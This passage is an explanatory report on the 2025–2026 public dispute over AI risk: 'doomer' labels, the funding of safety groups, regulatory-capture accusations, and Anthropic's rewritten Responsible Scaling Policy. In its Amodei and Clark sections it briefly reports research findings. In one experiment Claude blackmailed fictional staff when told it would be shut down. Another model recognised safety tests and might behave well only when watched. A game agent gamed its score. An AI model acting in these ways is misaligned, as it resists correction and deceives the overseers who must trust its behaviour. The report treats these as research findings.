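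Huang had a stronger case on jobs. Ma (2026), in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*, reports that he worried graduates would avoid software engineering just as the United States needed more engineers. Huang estimated that AI had created more than half a million jobs in a few years, and data from the hiring site Indeed showed rising demand for software engineers. He distinguished a job's tasks, such as writing code, from its purpose, such as solving a customer's problem. He argued that if code became cheaper, people would want far more of it.

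This is a real answer to Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, but it doesn't yet refute the warning, which covered the five years from 2025. It is also irrelevant to the risk of extinction. Huang nevertheless called each fear "complete nonsense" in July, in an interview at the opening of a Texas plant that builds Nvidia systems, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington*. He said that scaring workers and companies away from AI was the greater danger. In January he had conceded that it was "too simplistic" to dismiss either the optimists or the pessimists entirely.

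LeCun was more concerned about mental health. His remark about cults followed the publication of messages from PauseAI's chat server in which people described "months of grief" and trouble sleeping. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, had heard from people who had stopped saving for retirement. Some expected AI to kill them, and others expected it to make everyone rich. Chollet thought both beliefs were cultish. In May 2026, after leaving Meta, LeCun told Axios that extinction fears were "extremely destructive" and had left a small proportion of high school students depressed (*AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that he urged students to go to college anyway.

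The distress in those messages seems genuine, and campaigners ought to care how their warnings affect teenagers. But the messages come from a group for people who are already alarmed, so they cannot show how common the problem is. The harm also does not show that the warning is false. LeCun himself accepted that a risk should not be dismissed just because it causes fear.

Some critics outside the industry made a different charge, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does today. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI's social effects, said in 2023 that much of the debate was "more rhetoric than grounded analysis". *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* later tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants and found no such effect. Online experiments can't measure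 how years of headlines affect legislators, but these are stronger evidence than any executive offered when accusing critics of doing harm.

Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment testing whether calling someone a "doomer" makes audiences discount what that person says. Large-scale research on how people talk about AI is still fairly rare, according to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026). The closest thing to a count of such attacks is *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks debates about AI risk into chains of reasoning. Only one speaker argued that doom talk resembles a religion, and one other attributed it to anxiety about status. Six argued that complacency and denial were delaying work on safety. The study counted arguments rather than labels, so it does not show how often anyone said "doomer".

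### Who pays for AI safety groups

In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen, who later helped fund Leading the Future, divided people who warned about AI into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", terms he borrowed from the economist Bruce Yandle. In his account, Baptists sincerely believe in the danger, and he compared them to members of a cult. Bootleggers stir up fear because regulation would protect their businesses from competition. Most later claims about the critics' money have portrayed them as one or the other.

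In November 2025, Sacks made the best-known claim about the Baptists, attributing Americans' distrust of AI to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by billionaires from effective altruism. That movement encourages people to use evidence and reason to do the most good they can. LeCun had earlier complained that a few radicals had "wealthy-yet-terrified donors" and great influence over regulators.

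Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with AI risk. According to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), she traced much of their money to a small circle of donors, including Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. She put their total spending on existential risk from AI at more than $1 billion. Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's organisation, was by far the largest source.

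Funders' own figures broadly support her. Simeon Campos, the critic of Responsible Scaling Policies, and Daniel Schiff describe Open Philanthropy as the field's main grantmaker in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, and put its grants at $330 million by 2023. Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it reports the following commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field:

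| Year | Committed |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million |
| 2025 | $351 million |
| 2026 | On track for more than $1 billion, including $352 million in August alone |

If these figures cover the same kinds of work as the earlier $330 million, one funder had committed about $850 million by the end of 2025. Sacks was therefore right that the field depends heavily on a few donors. He had much less evidence that they had bought a propaganda campaign. Campos and Schiff list research grants, fellowships, conferences and courses among the things Open Philanthropy paid for. It also funded MIRI, which wants AI development to stop, and gave $30 million to OpenAI, which some people in the movement think sped up the race.

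Some safety groups do pay for publicity. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that ControlAI, a campaign group, had sponsored popular video creators. One paid collaboration on YouTube drew 1.6 million views, while all the videos on ControlAI's own channel drew just over 8,000 in 2025 and 2026. But the newspaper described this as a change of strategy for a movement whose donors had spent a decade trying to persuade elite institutions. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who posts as lukeprog, credited most concrete progress to people who had worked behind the scenes for years.

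Sacks cited a poll as evidence of the campaign's effect. In it, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 percent of Americans. But the two countries differ in many other ways that could explain the gap. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not about extinction. If the campaign's donors had been shaping public opinion, people would presumably fear what the donors fear.

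Open Philanthropy replied that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits, and that leaders of both parties shared its concern. Adelstein added that a risk does not become less serious because some wealthy people agree that it exists. That is correct, though it is reasonable to ask who funds a group when it makes claims that outsiders can't check. Anyone can examine the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, regardless of who funds the person explaining it.

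Concentrated funding also affects which arguments people hear. Campos and Schiff report the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", shaped by an unusual set of shared ideas. If one funder dominates such a field, researchers with different ideas may struggle to get started. This objection is more serious than the claim about propaganda, and it can hold even if everyone involved is sincere.

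By 2026 critics had also begun to ask where the donors' money came from. Pirate Wires reported that people who had recently made fortunes in AI were likely to give through a few funders linked to effective altruism, such as Coefficient Giving. Those donors might have a conflict of interest, but it would incline them to go easy on AI companies, since a halt would hurt the businesses that made them rich.

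### Do the warnings serve the biggest companies?

In a post of 29 October 2023, reproduced by DailyAI, LeCun accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of "massive corporate lobbying" and attempted regulatory capture, which means shaping an industry's rules to suit the companies they are meant to restrain. He said that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were giving them ammunition. In October 2025, Sacks wrote that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). In January 2026, Huang suggested that people who asked governments for regulation wanted to "suffocate startups".

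Some evidence from 2023 supports the claim that large AI companies wanted regulation to protect them. OpenAI and Microsoft supported government licences for training very large models, which large companies can afford more easily than start-ups can. The evidence from later bills is weaker. OpenAI, Google and Meta all objected to California's SB 1047, which counts against the claim. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, exempts smaller developers from its main duties.

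Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Amodei also rejected the charge and that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic. That same week, OpenAI's Jason Kwon defended the company's subpoenas by asking whether Elon Musk was behind its critics. Safety groups described Sacks's and Kwon's allegations as an attempt to intimidate them, according to Zeff's (2025) *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*.

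Alexander, a blogger sympathetic to the safety movement, made a fuller reply in October 2026. Most of the researchers in the 2024 survey were academics with no company affiliation. Kokotajlo had risked about $2 million in equity to criticise OpenAI freely. A 62-page record of a debate in October 2013 shows Amodei discussing the danger of superintelligence before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. It therefore seems unlikely that he invented this fear to promote a company he founded years later.

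Alexander's evidence shows that the fear is sincere and widespread, but a sincere person can still propose rules that happen to suit their company, so each proposal has to be judged by what it would do. The people making the accusation also had interests at stake. LeCun worked for Meta, which gave many of its models away and had reason to fear licensing. Huang was lobbying to sell more chips to China, while Amodei wanted tighter export controls. These interests don't refute their arguments, just as Moskovitz's donations don't refute the case for AI safety.

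### Warnings that deserved criticism

Some warnings have been wrong. About ten years ago Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete. AI is now common in radiology, yet hospitals still can't find enough radiologists, and Hinton has admitted that he put too much weight on analysing images, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"*. In May 2026 Altman told a Sydney audience that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then, and that his intuitions were "just off", CTV News reported. The same week Huang called it "too lazy" for chief executives to blame layoffs on AI, since some had cut jobs before the technology was useful enough to replace anyone.

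Other warnings are too vague to assess. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found that Bengio used "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" interchangeably, although a disaster can kill thousands of people without threatening the species. Opponents of the warnings often used their terms just as loosely.

Many of the warnings that Huang and Lehane complained about came from companies selling AI. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* argues that these companies' founders repeatedly told the public that AI could replace people or worse, then seemed baffled when people believed them. That criticism applies to Altman and Amodei but not to PauseAI or Encode, which have no product to sell.

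## Companies' claim to the middle ground between doomers and accelerationists (2025 and 2026)

In 2025 and 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all presented their approach as the sensible course between panic about AI and complacency about it. They warned that AI could be catastrophic but sold it anyway, so they had to explain why their companies should neither stop developing it nor ignore the danger.

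A company that claims the middle ground treats critics who want reform as partners who disagree with it about details, such as whether a safety law should require audits. It places those who want development halted at one of the extremes, and can then reject their demand as extreme without showing what is wrong with it.

### Amodei's dispute with Huang

"I get very angry when people call me a doomer," Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a podcast on 30 July 2025, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025). He also rejected a claim associated with Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that Amodei thinks only he can build AI safely and so wants to control the whole industry. Amodei called this "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard".

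Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, felt he understood the harm of slow research because his father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50 percent to about 95 percent in the next three or four years. He thought Anthropic had often explained AI's benefits better than people who call themselves optimists or accelerationists. He also called some doomers' argument that nobody can build AI safely "nonsense" and "intellectually and morally unserious".

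Nvidia replied that "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" would stifle innovation and make AI less safe. Anthropic pointed out that the transparency standard Amodei wanted would apply to Anthropic too. Neither Amodei nor Huang wanted AI development to stop, but Amodei's warnings and support for regulation made him the pessimist in the argument. Huang was still criticising such warnings in 2026.

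### Clark's essay and Sacks's attack

Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark took less care to sound moderate. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), a speech he gave at a Berkeley conference and published on 13 October, compares humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but Clark argues that people who turn on the light today find "true creatures", AI systems that nobody fully understands.

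Clark called himself a technology optimist because he expected AI to go further than almost anyone thought. He was also "deeply afraid", partly because developers can't reliably give AI the goals they intend. In 2016 he and Amodei had described an AI agent that was meant to finish a boat race in a video game but instead drove in circles and repeatedly set itself on fire, because that earned more points. He was also afraid because AI systems had begun to write parts of the code for their successors.

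Clark defines a technology pessimist as someone who thinks human-level AI is impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, is an optimist by that definition. Clark can therefore be optimistic about how capable AI will become while fearing what it might do, and holding both views does not place him halfway between doomers and accelerationists.

In the speech, Clark welcomed critics who want reform. He urged people who worry about jobs, mental health or misaligned AI to "force us" to publish information about those problems, and he wanted companies to listen more to labour groups and religious leaders. He did not invite anyone to make Anthropic stop, though he predicted that a public crisis could make far more drastic policies possible.

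The next day David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, responded to a post by Clark by accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture. Pietsch reports that Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. According to The Decoder, Clark defended California's SB 53 by comparing it to the labels on food and medicine. Clark argued that openness now could help AI avoid the "reactive, restrictive" regulation that nuclear power had faced, an argument designed to appeal to people who dislike regulation.

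On 21 October Amodei published a longer reply, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). It does not name Sacks, but Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) links it to his criticism. Amodei emphasised how much Anthropic and the administration agreed on. Anthropic had a $200 million agreement with the Department of War. The company had opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, but so had the Senate, by 99 votes to 1. Amodei also endorsed Vice President JD Vance's remark that AI would "probably" both help and hurt people.

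Clark told a conference of AI insiders that he was deeply afraid. Eight days after Clark published the speech, Amodei issued a statement to Washington that mentioned neither extinction nor loss of control. The two texts don't contradict each other, but they show that a company claiming the middle ground can lean towards whichever side it is addressing.

### What Amodei meant by "doomerism"

Amodei gave the fullest version of the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words published on 26 January 2026. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings.

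Amodei used "doomerism" to mean the belief that doom is inevitable, which he considered false and self-fulfilling, and, more broadly, thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". He applied the broader sense to "some of the least sensible voices" of 2023 and 2024, who often became prominent through sensational social media accounts. He wrote that they used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it, which he thought made a backlash inevitable. He contrasted them with people who had thought about the risks for years in "an analytic and sober way".

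Amodei then described two opposite positions on whether AI could turn against people. The first is that it can't, because developers train AI to do what people ask, so there is no more reason to worry about it than about a Roomba deciding to murder someone. A footnote attributes this view to Yann LeCun. The second, which he said many doomers hold, is that training will inevitably teach advanced AI to seek power, because power helps with almost any task. Amodei did not name anyone who holds the second view. Harlan Stewart, a critic of the essay, objected that this omission gave Amodei plausible deniability. The omission also makes it hard to check whether he described the view fairly.

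Amodei rejected both the doomer and accelerationist positions but conceded much to people worried about AI. He wrote that AI misalignment was "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening" and that the world was much closer to real danger than in 2023. In an experiment, Anthropic's researchers told its model Claude that it would be shut down, and Claude sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees in charge. Another Claude model recognised some safety tests as tests, so a dangerous model might behave well only while researchers were watching. Amodei also doubted LeCun's prediction that good AI systems would keep bad ones in check, because companies train their models in similar ways and the models could all fail together.

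Reform critics could work with most of his remedies. He supported transparency laws such as SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and thought stronger rules should wait for stronger evidence. Encode, which had helped pass both laws, could argue with him about what the next law should require.

He rejected a halt outright, calling the idea of stopping AI, "or even substantially slowing" it, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that if one company stopped, others would build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, he said, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody had a way to enforce an agreement with them. He preferred to deny those countries advanced chips, so that democracies could use their lead to build AI more carefully. This is a serious argument against a halt, and it doesn't depend on his description of some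 people as quasi-religious.

### Replies from people who were more worried

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with the essay's core message but objected to how it treated people who think the risk is very high. He put the chance that misaligned AI takes over at about 40 percent. He accepted that some people with high estimates are sensational and unreasonable, but said the same is true of some people with low estimates, and that Amodei would not want readers to judge him by them. He added that some of Anthropic's own alignment researchers thought the risk was much higher than Amodei did.

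Greenblatt's 40 percent estimate rests on what could happen after AI reaches human level. If AI takes over AI research, it could quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and he doesn't expect today's methods to control them. He thought Amodei relied too heavily on how current models behave, which is an ordinary disagreement about evidence. His estimate also doesn't treat doom as inevitable, so he doesn't fit Amodei's narrower definition of a doomer.

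Amodei argued that the case for inevitable power-seeking assumes an AI with one narrow goal, whereas real models have a messy mixture of humanlike traits. Yudkowsky replied that writers use a single goal only to simplify the explanation, and that a superintelligence with a hundred goals would behave the same way. His reply answers the objection about the number of goals, but it doesn't settle whether future systems will pursue any goal as single-mindedly as he expects. Neither man can test this yet because those systems don't exist.

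Amodei's complaint about tone has problems too. Three months earlier, his co-founder had called AI "a real and mysterious creature", which sounds at least as much like science fiction as most of what halt advocates write. Sacks also criticized Anthropic despite its generally sober language, which suggests that such language does not protect people from a backlash. Some of the opposition came from investors such as Marc Andreessen, who had financial reasons to resist regulation whatever tone its supporters used.

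Some supporters of a halt are calm people who did not become well known through sensational social media accounts, such as the Nobel laureates who signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

### How Hassabis and Altman described themselves

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was milder about his critics. In his July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he argued that "cautious optimism" is the right strategy when the stakes are high and even experts disagree. He proposed an American standards body, funded mainly by industry and modelled on the one that oversees stockbrokers. Companies would at first volunteer their most capable models for testing up to 30 days before release. Later, a model would have to pass the tests before a company could offer it in the United States. If necessary, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading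 companies, so Hassabis's middle position allowed for something Amodei had called untenable in January.

Halt advocates accepted much of what Demis Hassabis said about the danger but objected to how little he proposed to do about it. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* quotes Connor Leahy as wanting governments to prohibit superintelligence, "not give industry regulatory power". Aaron Scher argued that Hassabis's own prediction, a change ten times as large as the Industrial Revolution and ten times as fast, was a reason to halt, not to start with voluntary standards.

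Sam Altman made the most explicit claim to the middle ground at a G20 event in North Carolina on 2 September 2026, where he said "We are the pragmatic centrists" and warned against both "blind optimism" and "doomerism" (Axios, 2026). He told Axios that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody", and within days that there had never been a better time to start a company. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* observed that neither claim was false and that OpenAI "needs both of them believed".

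Earlier that year, after the attack on his home, Altman had written that he welcomed "good-faith criticism and debate", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. But a company may doubt the good faith of a group that wants reform and not treat it as a partner. OpenAI had treated Encode, a reform critic, as a possible front for Elon Musk.

### What being in the middle proves

Criticism from both sides is very weak evidence that people in the middle have the balance right, though they often take it as a sign that they do. Suppose three people put the chance of an AI takeover at zero, 10 percent and 40 percent. The other two will both criticize the person who said 10 percent, whichever of the three is correct.

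The location of the middle also depends on which extremes someone chooses:

| If the extremes are | The middle includes |
|---|---|
| "AI can't turn against people" and "AI will inevitably turn against people" | Amodei's view, but also Greenblatt's 40 percent |
| No AI safety laws and an immediate halt | SB 53, but also the much stricter SB 1047 |
| No AI safety laws and Stop AI's permanent ban, which would destroy existing models | SB 53, but also PauseAI's treaty for a pause |

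PauseAI could therefore call itself centrist as easily as OpenAI can. It could cite the Future of Life Institute's poll, in which most Americans wanted superintelligence to wait until it was safe. Agreeing with a pollster is much easier than accepting the sacrifices a treaty would require, but the poll makes it hard to call delaying superintelligence a fringe idea.

What counts as the middle ground can also change quickly. In July 2025 Amodei was angry that people called him a doomer who "wants to slow things down". Goertzel (2026) recounts in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that by September 2026 Amodei was asking frontier companies to slow down, with support from Altman, Musk and, more cautiously, Hassabis. Amodei may have had good reasons to change his mind. But if slowing down was sensible in September, the fact that it was outside the middle ground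 in January doesn't show that it was wrong then.

### The costs the companies accept

The companies' better argument is that there are dangers on both sides and that they make sacrifices to reduce them. Amodei wrote that building AI slowly enough to make it safe conflicts with keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian countries, and that an overreaction to AI-assisted terrorism could lead to a surveillance state. His father's death had also taught him that delay has victims. On this view, a company ends up between the camps because it weighs dangers that each camp neglects.

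Taking the middle ground has had some real drawbacks. Anthropic restricts sales to Chinese-controlled companies and says it loses significant short-term revenue as a result. Its support for SB 53 also helped provoke an attack from the White House. Altman told Axios he expected safety progress to set the pace of OpenAI's work from then on, but that was a prediction and not yet a drawback.

So far Anthropic has prospered despite the drawbacks of speaking out on policy. Amodei himself noted that its valuation had risen more than sixfold in the year it had been doing so. Quartz wrote that his essay also read as a "positioning statement", since he was helping to lead the rush for the trillions of dollars he described as a trap.

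Going ahead endangers everyone, including people who never agreed to it. Greenblatt estimated that even if Anthropic had a three-month lead, the chance of an AI takeover would be perhaps 20 percent. Amodei can answer that others would impose the same danger if Anthropic stopped, but that answer depends on his claim that nobody could enforce a wider halt. Greenblatt thinks governments could enforce a slowdown, for example by each destroying a large share of their computing power, though he doubts they have the political will.

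Amodei allowed that "much more significant action" might eventually be justified, given stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger", but he set no threshold for that evidence. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had set a threshold for pausing its own training, but it dropped that commitment the month after the essay appeared.

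## Anthropic's revised scaling policy and its replies to critics (February to July 2026)

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in which it dropped its promise to stop training if a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready. Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word. Its employees replied in unusual detail and conceded several points. By July the company had revised the new policy four times but had not restored the promise.

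### From required safeguards to recommendations

Anthropic had been loosening the policy since 2024, but *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last edition before the rewrite, still called the RSP "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. It matched each dangerous ability with a required AI Safety Level (ASL) of protection. If Anthropic could not show that a model fell well short of a threshold, the company would treat the model as having crossed it.

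In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to relax its safeguards only in an extreme emergency. It widened this exception in the second version of the policy, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. Under that version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards, but Anthropic had to acknowledge the danger and press the American government to regulate.

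Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic promised to promote these recommendations to the industry but wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
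| A model that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | The same safeguards or better |
| A model that could help expert teams develop worse weapons | ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic had not yet defined | ASL-3 safeguards for a wider range of uses, with stronger ones recommended to the industry |
| A model that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher | ASL-3 security, and a written case that Anthropic had made the risk of misaligned goals acceptable | No threshold |
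| A model that could dramatically speed up AI research | At least ASL-4 security, to stop states stealing the model | Research into better security and closer internal monitoring, with protection against states recommended to the industry |
| If the safeguards are not ready | Make the risk acceptable in some other way or stop, unless the escape clause applies | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors |

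Version 3.0 also added three things, including the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic described as "not hard commitments" but promised to grade itself on. One goal is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for signs of misconduct by employees or models.

Risk Reports, due every three to six months, must explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. They also cover models that only employees can use, if these pose significant extra risks. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The report must also describe what Anthropic has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

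The policy required the third addition, external review, only if a report covered a "highly capable" model and Anthropic had cut so much from the public version that outsiders could not judge its conclusions. It defined a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold for entry-level research, but added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it dropped the threshold. Crossing it would probably not have forced a halt, which weakens the suspicion that Anthropic dropped it because a model was getting close. Anthropic had been using ASL-3 safeguards since May 2025, and it had just published a report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, which covered much of what the written case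 required.

### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic's revised policy still included two promises to delay, both limited to highly capable models. One applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic would then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, and would "delay AI development and deployment as needed" to get one. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

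The other applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make "strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained". Anthropic would then match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay until it could. It also promised a "significant effort" to adopt any better safeguard a rival used, if this would be no more burdensome for Anthropic than for the rival, but said it would not necessarily delay to do so.

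Neither promise applies if the race is close and even one serious competitor is careless. The policy therefore imposes no delay in the situation that prompted the rewrite, which Anthropic thought had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. The evidence requirements narrow the promises further, because companies rarely know how capable their rivals' unreleased models are. Anthropic warned that it would often lack the information to tell whether either promise applied.

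Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic also changed its starting point. Under the old policy, it began with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not adopt similar ones, much as OpenAI can under its 2025 framework. Under the new policy, it begins with weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them if its competitors are careful or far behind.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

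In its announcement, Anthropic credited the old policy with pushing it to build better safeguards and encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to publish similar frameworks. But it said three problems had combined to make the policy unworkable:

- It often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that better models were available before they finished.
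- Governments had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness than safety.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest security standards. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the competitive argument more bluntly, telling TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

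Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it at much greater length in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had begun pushing for the change in February 2025, a month after joining Anthropic full-time.

Karnofsky mainly argued that the old rules distorted the company's work. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and staff understood that they would then have to protect the models from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no way to do this in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that it amounted to a pause. Staff therefore had an incentive to conclude that models had not crossed the thresholds. They were also planning for a standard they could not reach instead of working out the best protection they could achieve.

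He contrasted this with the work on ASL-3, where the policy had made many departments cooperate to stop people from tricking Claude into helping with biological weapons. He thought that cooperation would not have happened without something like the RSP. He wasn't sure the result was worth the effort, but he concluded that goals work best when they are ambitious and achievable.

Karnofsky also doubted that a pause by Anthropic alone would alarm anyone. He expected that, in the current political climate, it would "make us look deluded and over-alarmist", encourage competitors and help them raise money. He did not rule out a future pause, and had written a private document on when one might be right, but he did not think he could define those circumstances precisely enough to promise one.

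The argument about competitors doesn't fully explain why Anthropic needed a new policy, because the escape clause already covered careless rivals. Karnofsky conceded that waiting to use it would not "have obviously been the wrong call". Williams and Freund give a better reason for acting early. To use the clause, Anthropic would have had to argue that its contribution to the danger was small, and it would have been tempted to argue this even when it was false.

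The point about incentives is persuasive, but it applies to the new policy too. Anthropic's remaining promises to delay depend on whether a model counts as highly capable, so staff who want to avoid a delay now have a reason to decide that it doesn't. Letting outsiders decide would reduce that temptation while keeping the commitment to delay. Karnofsky answered that such outside review was still experimental and that Anthropic might not find a suitable reviewer in time.

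Some forum readers had little sympathy for Anthropic's complaint about unclear thresholds, since Anthropic had written them. Another participant challenged these readers to name anyone who had proposed better thresholds, and no one gave a convincing example. In 2023, Simeon Campos had asked for numerical estimates of the risk. These would have shown how uncertain Anthropic was, but would not have supplied the missing evidence about biology.

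### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the RSP, and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he accepted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects evidence of how that impression spread. Oliver Habryka, who had questioned the company about its non-disparagement agreements in 2024, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound Anthropic to a mast. He said some told him that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers.

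Habryka also quoted a 2023 exchange with Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who had called RSPs "pauses done right". When someone complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and called such complaints "exceedingly lazy takes". He cited Anthropic's commitment to develop the conditions for halting scaling beyond ASL-3 by the time it reached that level. In March 2025, two months before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each new level in advance.

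Hubinger replied in 2026 that he had only said where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. He said he had always thought RSPs would work by becoming regulation, and since that now seemed extremely unlikely, he agreed that people should expect less from them. Habryka objected that the most important condition had turned out to be whether Anthropic's leaders thought pausing was a good idea, a condition the RSP had not mentioned.

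Hubinger's defence holds if his comment is read literally. But people who ask when a company will pause want to know what it will do, and they learn little from a threshold that the company can remove before reaching it.

Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, conceded more. He thought much of the original text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments sound "much more ironclad" than they were, which showed "pretty poor judgement". He included himself among those who had acted poorly. He also replied point by point to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who had asked whether Anthropic had benefited from that impression:

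| What Ó hÉigeartaigh said Anthropic or its staff used the promise for | Thomas's reply |
|---|---|
| Dismissing critics | This had probably happened, but Hubinger's comment was a bad example |
| Recruiting people worried about safety | It played some role, though talk of not pushing the frontier of AI abilities mattered more |
| Arguing for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation | The aim was to show that such rules worked, so that governments would adopt them |
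| Attracting safety-conscious investors, which Ó hÉigeartaigh thought plausible but could not confirm | No comment on internal fundraising |

Ó hÉigeartaigh had also asked when Anthropic decided that its commitments depended on a favourable environment. Thomas knew of no single moment, but said that many staff could see early discussions of something like version 3.0 by January 2025. Outsiders therefore kept relying on the promise for about a year while staff discussed whether to drop it.

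Anthropic openly withdrew its promise to pause before the promise had forced it to stop. That was better than breaking it in secret, as Mowshowitz acknowledged. But the promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold even when pausing required a large sacrifice, and Anthropic withdrew it because it expected to face that situation. For someone who had joined the company or softened their criticism because of the promise, withdrawing it was little different from breaking it. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in claims that people had relied on the promise in this way, though he was surprised by how few specific cases he had seen.

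Many of the people who accused Anthropic of breaking a promise did not want it to keep that promise. Habryka thought the old policy was "obviously unworkable" and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people who break promises should still be held to account. He also wanted Anthropic to stop building more capable models and campaign for a pause, though not because of the RSP. He thought a company that stopped because of the RSP would look as if it had accidentally trapped itself and now wanted to hold everyone else back.

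### Goals that Anthropic grades itself

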